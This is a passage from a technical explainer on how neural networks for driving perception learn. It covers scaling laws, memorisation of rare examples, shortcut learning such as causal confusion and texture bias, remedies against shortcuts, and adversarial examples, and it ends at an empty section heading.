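Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the order holds for small photographs. Refinetti and colleagues had not yet tested it on ImageNet, because they would have needed an image generator for each of its thousand classes. They also mention that birds and ships in CIFAR-10 usually have a blue background, so a network can get some information about the class from average colour before it has learned any shape.

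### From training time to the size of the dataset

A network also tends to learn common patterns before rare ones. If a pattern appears in a fraction p of the images, only those images push the weights towards learning it. In the simplest case, where the loss is averaged over all images and patterns do not affect one another, each step multiplies the error on the pattern by 1 − ηp, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5, removing 99% of the error takes about 90 steps for a pattern found in one image out of 10, and about 92,000 steps for a pattern found in one out of 10,000.

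Longer training cannot make up for examples missing from the dataset. But as developers add data, networks pass through stages much like those within a single training run. When Refinetti and colleagues trained their single neuron on few examples, it did no better than if they had trained it on the featureless imitation. It needed more examples to benefit from the higher-order statistics.

For large networks, the average loss often follows a power law:

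L(D) ≈ E + B / D^β

Here D is the number of training examples, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β are constants fitted to experiments. The smaller β is, the more data it takes to reduce the loss. If β is 0.3, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 10 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes more than 2,000 times as much. According to *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Hestness and colleagues found this pattern in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that power laws held for language models across seven orders of magnitude.

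### Why the average improves so steadily

Average loss can fall smoothly even when performance on particular tasks improves suddenly. Michaud and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed in a share of cases proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A network that has learned the first n skills still fails whenever it needs a later one, and adding up those cases gives a loss proportional to 1/n^α.

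Now suppose each skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples to learn. The rarest skill learned from D examples then has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss falls as

L ∝ D^(−α/(1+α))

With α = 1, a network trained on four times as much data learns twice as many skills, and its loss halves. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with many separate subtasks of this kind. The network learned each subtask fairly suddenly, but the average loss over all of them fell smoothly. Their evidence from real language models is weaker, because they had to infer the skills by grouping examples that pushed the weights in similar directions.

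More recent accounts explain power laws without assuming that models learn separate skills. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from the idea that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. When most features overlap, widening the model reduces this interference, and the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width, whether or not the feature frequencies follow a power law. This explains the benefit of larger models rather than of more data.

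In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) predict the data scaling exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two words fades with distance, and how much a longer context helps to predict the next word. In their account, more data lets the model use longer contexts.

If Michaud and colleagues are right, a driving company's network can fail on a rare kind of scene for years while its average score improves, and then learn it once the dataset contains enough examples. If that kind of scene appears once per million scenes and the network needs 100 examples to learn it, the company needs about 100 million scenes. If more data instead improves the network a little at everything, its performance on rare scenes should improve along with the rest. Both accounts come from work on language models,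 so they do not settle the question for perception.

### What more data and computation did for Waymo

Baniodeh and colleagues, most of whom work at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, tested scaling on the prediction and planning stages of driving. Their models received the output of perception (such as the positions and speeds of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights) rather than camera images. Each model used 5 seconds of history to predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds. The training data came from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers.

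The team trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million weights, at seven levels of computation. For a fixed amount of computation C, they looked for the number of weights N and the number of examples D that gave the lowest loss, and found

N ∝ C^(0.63 ± 0.08) and D ∝ C^(0.44 ± 0.06)

With ten times the computation, the best model would have about 4.3 times as many weights and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so more of the computation went to training on additional examples. The team suspects this is because ordinary driving dominates the data, so a model needs a lot of data before it has trained on enough examples of the less common manoeuvres.

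The loss fell as computation increased, but a power law with an added constant fitted it much better than a power law alone. The constant could reflect uncertainty that no model can remove, because nobody can know what another driver will do. It could also come from the limited dataset, from overlap between training examples, or from details that perception leaves out of the scene description. In the last case, better sensing might reduce the loss even though more data of the same kind would not.

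A lower loss in predicting recorded traffic does not guarantee better driving, because a model's own small errors can take it to places that its training did not cover, as ALVINN's did. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore adapted the models to follow a route and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations, where the model's actions affect what happens next. They counted a drive as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

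Failures fell as training computation increased. This is encouraging because in earlier comparisons between different planning methods, better prediction scores often did not mean better driving. The team describes the decline as similar to a power law but acknowledges that it tested too narrow a range of computation to establish one. The failure count also includes differences in pace as well as collisions, so collisions may not have fallen at the same rate as total failures.

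Data about other drivers can partly replace data from a company's own driving. In a smaller experiment, the team trained only on the movements of surrounding traffic, leaving out those of the test vehicle. The team estimated that ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration by its own drivers. But Waymo's own vehicles recorded the observations, so miles recorded some other way might be less useful.

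### Why rare examples are worth memorising

Driving data has a long tail, meaning many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Labels usually do not distinguish these kinds. For example, "pedestrian" covers someone pushing a bicycle, someone in a wheelchair and someone carrying a mattress. Networks can learn to separate such kinds without separate labels for them. Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, found that networks that generalised well also distinguished subclasses, such as different types of flower, when the labels gave only the broader class.

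A network may have only one training example of a rare kind of image. Vitaly Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the network should fit that example even if nothing else in the data supports its label. The learning method can't distinguish a mistake from the only training example of a real kind that will turn up again, because both look like a single odd image. If the example is a mistake, memorising it does little harm as long as few new images resemble it.

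Feldman's theory quantifies how much error a model adds by not fitting such examples. If a dataset has n examples and the frequencies of the different kinds have a long tail, a kind that appears once has an expected frequency of about 1/n. Ignoring one such kind therefore adds almost nothing to the error. But if a fixed share of the training examples are the only ones of their kind, ignoring them all adds a fixed amount to the error, however large n is. Without a long tail, the argument is much weaker, because a lone example is then more likely to be a mistake.

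Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real image classifiers. They defined the memorisation of an example as

P(network classifies it correctly | it was in the training set) − P(network classifies it correctly | it was not)

If networks classify a picture correctly 90% of the time when it was in their training data and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the picture's memorization score is 0.7. A training example's influence on a test image is the difference in accuracy on that image between networks trained with the example and networks trained without it. To estimate these numbers, Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with each example to those trained without it.

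Many examples in ImageNet and CIFAR-100 had high memorisation scores. Removing them lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of random examples. Often, a single memorised training image strongly influenced how the network classified one test image, and the two usually looked very similar. This fits Feldman's theory, although some of the pairs were near-duplicates, such as two photographs of the same object. Scenes on a new street are rarely near-duplicates of recorded ones, so a perception network may gain less from memorising a single scene than these benchmarks suggest.

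### Estimating how many kinds of scene are missing

Memorisation cannot help with a kind that has no examples at all. A method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how often such kinds will appear. If N₁ kinds appear exactly once among N recorded scenes, then

P(next scene is of a kind never seen) ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose a company has recorded 1,000,000 scenes, and 2,000 kinds of scene appear exactly once. The estimate is that about one new scene in 500 (2,000 / 1,000,000) will be of a kind the company has not recorded. The estimate comes from treating each recorded scene in turn as if it were new. A scene's kind is missing from the rest of the collection only if that scene is its only example, which is true of 2,000 of the million scenes.

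The same method can quantify Feldman's argument. The kinds that appear once have a total probability of about 2N₂/N, where N₂ is the number of kinds that appear twice. If N₂ is 500, the kinds that appear once make up about one scene in 1,000. A network that learned nothing from kinds it saw only once would then have learned nothing about three new scenes in 1,000 rather than two.

More driving reduces this share, but slowly. If the frequency of the k-th most common kind falls as 1/k², the share of scenes that belong to unseen kinds is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scenes collected. The company would need 4 million scenes to get from one in 500 to one in 1,000, and about 10 billion to reach one in 50,000. The exponent is the same as in Michaud and colleagues' account with α = 1, because in both cases the remaining error comes from kinds that are still too rare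 in the data.

The estimate assumes that the scenes are independent random draws from the roads where the company will operate. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so counting them separately would make rare kinds look common and N₁ too small. The estimate also depends on how finely scenes are divided into kinds. An unseen kind is not necessarily dangerous, since a network may handle a bus in a new colour well.

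### What curation and targeted collection change

Curation means choosing which recordings to train on. Its simplest form is removing duplicates and invalid data. Baniodeh and colleagues did this and sampled short segments from nearly 6 million drives to keep the dataset varied. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues that used 4 million demonstrations in 23 kinds of scenario. In that experiment, increasing the share of rare (long-tail) scenarios clearly improved the results.

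Sorscher and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that, when pruning a training set, it is better to keep the hard examples if data are plentiful and the easy ones if data are scarce. A network with little data has yet to learn the common patterns, so it would learn less from a set of unusual examples.

Targeted collection goes further by looking for rare cases on the road. For example, software in each car could save a recording when the driver brakes hard or when camera and radar disagree. Suppose a fleet meets a billion scenes and a certain kind appears once per million, which makes 1,000 cases. If the software saves half of them, along with 0.1% of all other scenes, annotators receive about a million recordings that include 500 of the rare kind. A random million would include about one. (Developers can also create rare scenes in simulation.)

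A collection like this no longer reflects how often objects appear on the road. Suppose a certain object is present in one out of 1,000 similar-looking regions, and developers include 100 times as many of those cases in the training data. The object's odds rise from 1:999 to 100:999. A network that fits the new data well will then output a probability of about 9% instead of 0.1%, and a car that brakes based on these probabilities will brake too often. Developers can correct this by dividing the odds by 100, but they need to know how common the object really is. They therefore still need a random sample of ordinary driving, both for this correction and for the Good–Turing estimate.

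Targeted collection works best for problems that produce a signal the software can detect. If a network mistakes an unfamiliar object for empty road and the driver simply steers around it, the software may not save the scene, and the fleet could pass many such objects without recording one.

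## How networks learn cues their designers did not intend

Collecting more data from the same roads does not remove a shortcut such as ALVINN's reliance on the grass verge, because the cue works in the new data too. A test set from those roads will not reveal the shortcut either.

### Why training favours an easy cue

Suppose developers train a network to tell image patches that contain a pedestrian from patches that do not, with equal numbers of each. In their recordings, 95% of the pedestrian patches have paving in the background and 95% of the others have asphalt. On the roads where the car will drive, guessing from the background is correct only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The network can also use the outline of a body. Some outlines are dim or partly hidden, so guessing from the outline is correct 90% of the time, both in the recordings and on the roads.

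If the two cues err independently, the best classifier for the training data weights each cue by its log-odds of being right. The weight is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the outline, so the classifier follows the background whenever they disagree. It is right 95% of the time in training and on any similar test set, but only 50% of the time on the new roads, where the outline alone would have been right 90% of the time. Better optimisation would not help, because no rule based on these two cues classifies more of the training patches correctly.

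Now suppose the outline is always right but takes longer to learn, as complicated patterns usually do. With the logarithmic loss, each example pushes on the network's output in proportion to 1 minus the score of the correct answer. At the start every score is 0.5, so 1,000 examples push with a total strength of 500. Once the network has learned the background, 950 examples have a score of 0.95 and push with a strength of 0.05 each, while the 50 exceptions push with 0.95 each, for a total of 95. The pressure to learn the outline has fallen by about four fifths, and half of what remains comes from 50 images that a flexible network could memorise. Researchers call this gradient starvation.

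The order in which a network learns cues is clear in a task where it must separate low handwritten digits from high ones, and the digits' colour usually matches the right class. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that the network learned colour almost at once, while the digit became the dominant cue only later. They measure the bias towards colour by comparing pairs of images. Let p be the chance that the network gives the same answer for two images of the same colour but different classes, and q the chance for two images of the same class but different colours. On this task their measure is (p + 1 − q)/2, which is 1 for a network that uses only colour and 0 for one that uses only the digit. Adding random noise to the images raised the bias, even though the noise carried no information about the class, and training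 on smaller batches lowered it.

Li, Gai and Zhang also prove that if a network makes any errors, a shortcut exists by their definition. The result follows from how broad that definition is, so it does little to help engineers find a particular shortcut.

A shortcut is spread across a network's layers, so engineers cannot remove it by repairing one part. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a small digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph, with the digit usually matching the class. They trained pairs of networks side by side, exposing some blocks of layers to these images and others to images with random digits. The early layers reduced accuracy mostly by encoding the false cue, and the later layers mostly by losing features that would have worked on clean images. No single block explained the whole loss of accuracy,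 and the pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that the researchers doubt a general method of repairing specific layers is possible.

### A hospital as a sign of pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a likely shortcut of this kind in medical images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, they trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the NIH images. A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images. One possible clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

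The team scored its pneumonia detector by how often it ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. A detector trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.93 on new images from them, but 0.82 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Ranking patients only by their hospital would have scored 0.86 on the first two. When the team widened the difference in pneumonia rates between those two hospitals, the detector's score rose there but did not improve in Indiana.

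The detector may still have used signs of the disease, since 0.82 is far better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but much of the high score could have come from recognising the hospital. A driving dataset would have the same weakness if, for example, most of its night scenes with pedestrians came from one city and one model of camera.

### Surface statistics

A cue can also be spread over the whole picture. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall layout to fine ones that carry detail. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the broad and medium waves, so a filter can remove many of the fine ones and leave objects recognisable.

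In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) removed some of the waves that make up an image to change its statistics without changing its subject. One filter removed all waves finer than a set limit. The other removed the same randomly chosen set of waves, about a tenth of the total, from every image. They trained a 200-layer network separately on the original CIFAR-10 and on each filtered version, and tested it each time on all three. The table gives the test errors in percent.

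| Training images | Unfiltered test | Fine waves removed | Random waves removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 |
| Fine waves removed | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 |
| Random waves removed | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 |
| All three versions | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 |

The network trained on randomly filtered images had the largest gap, 28 percentage points. On photographs of house numbers, the largest gap was about 8 points. A 92-layer network did about as badly as the 200-layer one, so greater depth did not help. Training on all three versions of the images nearly closed the gaps, but Jo and Bengio suspected that the network had only become robust to those particular filters.

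In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), networks trained on images with one kind of distortion classified such images more accurately than people did. But a network trained on images with random black and white pixels did no better than chance on images with uniform grey noise, even though the two kinds of noise look much the same to people.

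### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks identify objects by shape or texture. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, chose it 22.1% of the time.

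Texture is a good cue on ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without information about their arrangement, had the right class among its top five predictions 70% of the time. The team then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and the patch network's top-five accuracy dropped to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, so the earlier reliance on texture came largely from the data. Adding repainted images to the ordinary ones also improved an object detector built on the network.

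Later work has found faults in the test. In many of the conflict images, the texture also fills the background, so it covers more area than the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the texture out of the background raised the shape score of ordinary networks as much as training on stylised images had. The score therefore depends partly on how the test images look.

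In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when the team cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The same architecture kept 62% on the 6-by-6 test after more modern training. Shuffling also adds false edges between the pieces, so some of the drop may occur because the images look strange. Even so, a network that relied mainly on texture should have lost more than 20% of its accuracy when the filter removed texture.

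The texture bias of 2018 is thus partly an artefact, but networks do use local detail more than people do. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new set of images with clearer cues and measured how highly a network ranks the correct class for each cue. On these images, ResNet-50 showed no clear preference between shape and texture, while two families of large vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape. They also recognised ordinary images better when they were more sensitive to both cues, so developers have little reason to suppress texture altogether.

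Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, fall between the older networks and people on the original test. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that most models from 2023 and 2024 made roughly 53% to 74% of their choices by shape. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved one model's figure between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Language may also help during training, since *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in classifiers of small images trained with text as well as labels. All these results concern single objects in photographs, so they do not establish how a driving system would recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

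### Copying the previous action

In driving, the strongest shortcut is often to repeat the previous action. If a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then pulls away, a recording at 10 frames per second has 300 frames in which the right action is to stay still and one in which it is to go. A network that repeats the driver's previous action gets 300 of these 301 frames right. When the network itself drives, however, the previous action is its own, so if the car is standing still, the network keeps it there after the light turns green.

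*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this causal confusion. Its main example is a car with a dashboard indicator that lights up when the driver brakes. A network that can see the indicator learns to brake when it is on, and predicts the recorded braking very well. But the indicator is an effect of braking, so nothing turns it on when there is no driver. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians in the road instead, so it drives better even though it has less information for predicting the recordings.

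De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on video games by adding the player's previous action to the picture as a small symbol. Networks given the symbol matched the actions in held-out recordings about as well as networks without it, but scored worse when they played. The researchers also cite a simulated driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a network given past frames predicted the human driver's actions better than one without them, but had about twice as many collisions when it drove.

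In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) reported a similar failure in the CARLA driving simulator. Cars stopped and never moved again because, in the training data, a speed of zero nearly always went with no acceleration. The researchers called this the inertia problem. They reduced it by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which forced the network to take more account of the scene.

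De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general remedy. They split the input into separate factors and trained one network that could work with any subset of them. They then searched for the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n factors, so the search depends on good guesses about which factors matter. Letting a network act to check whether it has confused a cause with an effect is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

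Waymo's engineers used a simpler method in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). They hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples, so that the network could not always extend the old path. This method requires engineers to suspect in advance which input is providing the unintended cue.

### Planning from the car's own speed

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found a related shortcut in a popular way of testing planners on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. In an open-loop test, a planner proposes a path for the next three seconds, but the car never follows it. The testers measure how far this path is from the one the human driver took.

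About 74% of the nuScenes driving dataset consists of driving straight ahead, where the car's current speed almost determines its path over the next three seconds. A planner that ignores a gentle acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared misplaces the car by only 0.9 metres after three seconds. A small network that received the car's speed, acceleration and steering, along with a command such as "turn left", but no camera images, had an average error of 0.35 metres. Two well-known camera-based planners that also received the car's own motion, VAD and UniAD, had average errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres.

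The team also found that corrupting VAD's camera images ruined its perception of the surroundings but changed its planned path little, whereas giving it a false speed changed the path a great deal. The cameras still contributed something, since the network without images planned paths that crossed the edge of the road 2.9% of the time, compared with 1.6% for UniAD. The usual distance measure did not show this difference.

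Newer tests give less credit for relying on the car's speed alone. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) leaves out most scenes in which carrying on at the same speed works well, and scores the planned path in a short simulation on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Constant speed earned about 21 points out of 100, a network without cameras 66, the better sensor-based planners about 84, and the human drivers 95. The test is only partly closed-loop, because other road users follow their recorded movements whatever the car does.

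*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a fully closed-loop test with 220 short simulated routes, each containing a difficult situation such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in. A planner without cameras completed none of them successfully. Two camera-based planners, UniAD and DriveAdapter, completed 16% and 33%, although UniAD's paths were closer to the recorded ones, with an average open-loop error of 0.73 metres against DriveAdapter's 1.01. A small open-loop error is therefore poor evidence of good driving. By 2025 a vision-language driving model, *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues), had reached 67% on the same routes.

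Closed-loop tests can also have shortcuts. Many CARLA systems receive points along the route. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) showed in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that networks learn to steer straight at the next point. If the car has drifted, this returns it to its lane, because the points lie on the lane's centre. But if the next point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner.

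### Training methods against shortcuts

Most remedies need some information about the shortcut before training. In worst-group training, developers divide the images into groups and reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over w: max over groups g of L_g(w)

L_g is the average loss in group g. The paving example would have four groups: pedestrians on paving, pedestrians on asphalt, empty paving, and empty asphalt. Developers therefore have to know the shortcut and label it in every training image, as Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*.

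Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) tested worst-group training in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* on pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the water birds appeared over water and 95% of the land birds over land, and 56 of the 4,795 pictures showed a water bird over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often over land and water. Accuracy on the worst group was 60% with plain training and 77% with worst-group training. The gain was limited because a large network can fit every group's training images exactly, which leaves no loss to reduce in any group. Strong weight decay prevented this exact fit, and accuracy on the worst group then rose to 85% with worst-group training but fell to 21% with plain training.

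Developers can often get similar results with less computation by discarding images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, as Idrissi and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. In the bird example, this would leave 56 images per group, so the method works best with a network already trained on other data.

Invariance penalties need less detailed labels. Developers only have to divide the data into environments, such as cities, in which the shortcut is not equally reliable. If paving is right 95% of the time in one city and 80% in another, its best weight is 2.94 in the first and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 in the second, so no single weight suits both. A cue that is right 90% of the time everywhere has the same best weight everywhere. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turn this into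 a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(s·f)/ds at s = 1)² ]

Rₑ is the loss in environment e, s rescales the network's outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero only if rescaling would not lower the loss in that environment, so the penalty favours cues with the same best weight in every environment. If the shortcut is equally reliable in every training city, the penalty has no effect on it.

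The team tested the penalty on coloured digits, some of them wrongly labelled. Colour was a good cue to the label in the two training environments, but this relationship was reversed in the test. Plain training reached 17% accuracy in the test and training with the penalty reached 67%, when no method could exceed 75%. The penalty has been much less successful on realistic photographs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared 14 methods on seven datasets, tuning all of them with the same care, and none beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average.

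In last-layer retraining, developers train a network in the ordinary way, then replace only its final layer, fitting the new one on a small dataset in which the groups are balanced. Only that small dataset needs group labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, raised worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures from 75% to 93%, though their plain network was already better than Sagawa and colleagues'. On photographs of faces, where the shortcut linked hair colour to gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 47% to 88%, about as good as worst-group training. The method can only use features that the remaining layers have kept, and Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the later of these layers tend to lose features.

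Masking removes the suspect part of the picture, or discourages the network from using it. Pomerleau used patches to do this with the grass verge, but he relied on knowing where the grass was. Sun and colleagues trained a separate network, using masks that people had drawn, to mark the relevant objects in a robot's camera image. They then penalised the robot's control network for attending to anything else. In four of their simulated tasks, one control network succeeded on average 88% of the time in familiar scenes and 54% when unrelated objects lay on the table. Training with the masks raised these averages to 92% in familiar scenes and 81% with unrelated objects.

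What is irrelevant is fairly clear for a robot picking up a mug, but on a street the background can matter. A bus stop or a ball rolling between parked cars makes a pedestrian more likely, and a mask drawn tightly around people would remove both. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use a method that needs no list of relevant objects. They find the regions that most affect the network's answer, obscure them and train on the altered images with the original labels, so that the network has to use other cues as well. They report that one large model gained 5.7 percentage points on ImageNet and 18 on drawings and other renditions of the same classes. The method can obscure relevant and irrelevant cues alike, so it makes the network use more cues without ensuring that they are relevant.

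A company that knows which shortcut its network uses and can label a small balanced set has good reason to try last-layer retraining first, because it takes little compute and the gains are large. If the company does not know the shortcut, as Pomerleau did not know about the verge before he reached the bridge, it cannot choose which groups to balance. Collecting data from more places is then the safer choice, since it can weaken shortcuts that nobody has identified.

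### Do networks learn abstractions?

Jo and Bengio took their results as evidence that the networks of 2017 were "not actually learning high level abstractions", meaning concepts such as "bird" that apply regardless of a picture's surface appearance. This would explain why a change that a person barely notices can ruin accuracy, why deeper networks did no better, and why training on one kind of noise gave no protection against another.

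The paper's own table is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim, that networks learn only surface statistics. A network trained only on images with high spatial frequencies removed misclassified 6.35% of ordinary photographs, barely more than the 5.22% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Even in the worst case, the error rate was 34%, compared with 90% for guessing. Much of what the network had learned therefore still worked when the statistics changed. A loss of accuracy after filtering shows that a network uses surface statistics, but doesn't show that it relies on them alone.

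Last-layer retraining is stronger evidence against the claim. If a new final layer can identify water birds over land with 93% accuracy, the layers below it must already largely separate the bird from the background. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the image-processing parts of vision-language models represent both texture and shape, but the language part tends to suppress one of them. In these cases the networks had learned the intended feature but given it too little weight.

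A separate feature for "bird" is still weaker than a concept in Jo and Bengio's sense, which would also have to work in new settings. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call it "fundamentally unclear" whether networks form such concepts. They study systems in which a network detects named concepts and a logical program draws conclusions from them, and they give an invented driving example.

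A driving program has a rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and it relies on a neural network to detect them. The network is trained only on whether the car should stop, and it learns to output "red light" for both. Every decision is correct in training and on a test set with the same rule. Engineers then add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the street. In an emergency with a pedestrian in the street, the network outputs "red light" and no pedestrian, so the car drives on. Labeling pedestrians and red lights separately would prevent the confusion, but annotators would have to label every concept the rules use.

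## Why small changes to an image can change the answer

People can see a shortcut such as paving or a grass verge once they know to look for it, but networks also respond to patterns too faint for people to notice. A small change to those patterns can change the answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network answers wrongly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's answer for a photograph by shifting each pixel value by at most the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

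### How tiny changes add up

Their explanation starts from a linear model, whose score is Σ wᵢxᵢ. Suppose each input may change by at most ε. The score moves furthest when every change has the same sign as its weight, and then

largest shift = ε Σ |wᵢ|

An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each value by a weight and adding the results, and the average size of a weight is 0.01. Changing every value by one brightness level out of 255 can then shift the score by up to 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds that the image contains a pedestrian, this shift can lower it from 3 to −2.9, which reduces the probability from 95% to about 5%.

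Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, because they mostly cancel. If all the weights have a size of 0.01 and the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015, which is nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from a chosen change. A network can therefore work well despite camera noise and still fail on a chosen change. Training with random noise does not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy handwritten digits misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

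Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same sum to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing a network's output along the straight line from an image to its altered version. The two images lay in different linear pieces of the network's function, and the line between them crossed more pieces than lines in random directions did. The network is therefore not strictly linear around the image, although small effects can still add up across many pieces. The sum also does not explain why a network trained on real photographs would give weight to patterns that nobody can see.

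### Regularities that are real but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that these patterns help to predict the label. They define a feature f as any number computed from the image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y f(x) ] > 0

and robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed change δ:

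E[ min over δ of y f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose two features both have an average of 0.5 in the first formula, and an allowed change can lower the first by 0.1, to 0.4, and the second by 2, to −1.5. The first feature is robust, but the second now indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training uses only unaltered images, so it does not favor the robust feature.

To show that networks use such fragile features, the team altered each training photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, the target. They then gave the photograph the target's label, so to a person the new dataset looks mislabelled. In one version they chose targets at random. In the other, each class had a fixed target, so that every cat, for example, had the label "deer". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The table gives the test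 accuracy in percent. (Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.)

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed-target result is more striking, because a network that learned only the visible content of those images would label every cat a deer and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The actual network classified 44% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and predict their class.

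This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that those that learned most from the altered images were also fooled most often by images made for the original network. This is a security problem for carmakers, because an attacker can develop altered images using a public network, without access to the one in the car.

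### Objections and replies

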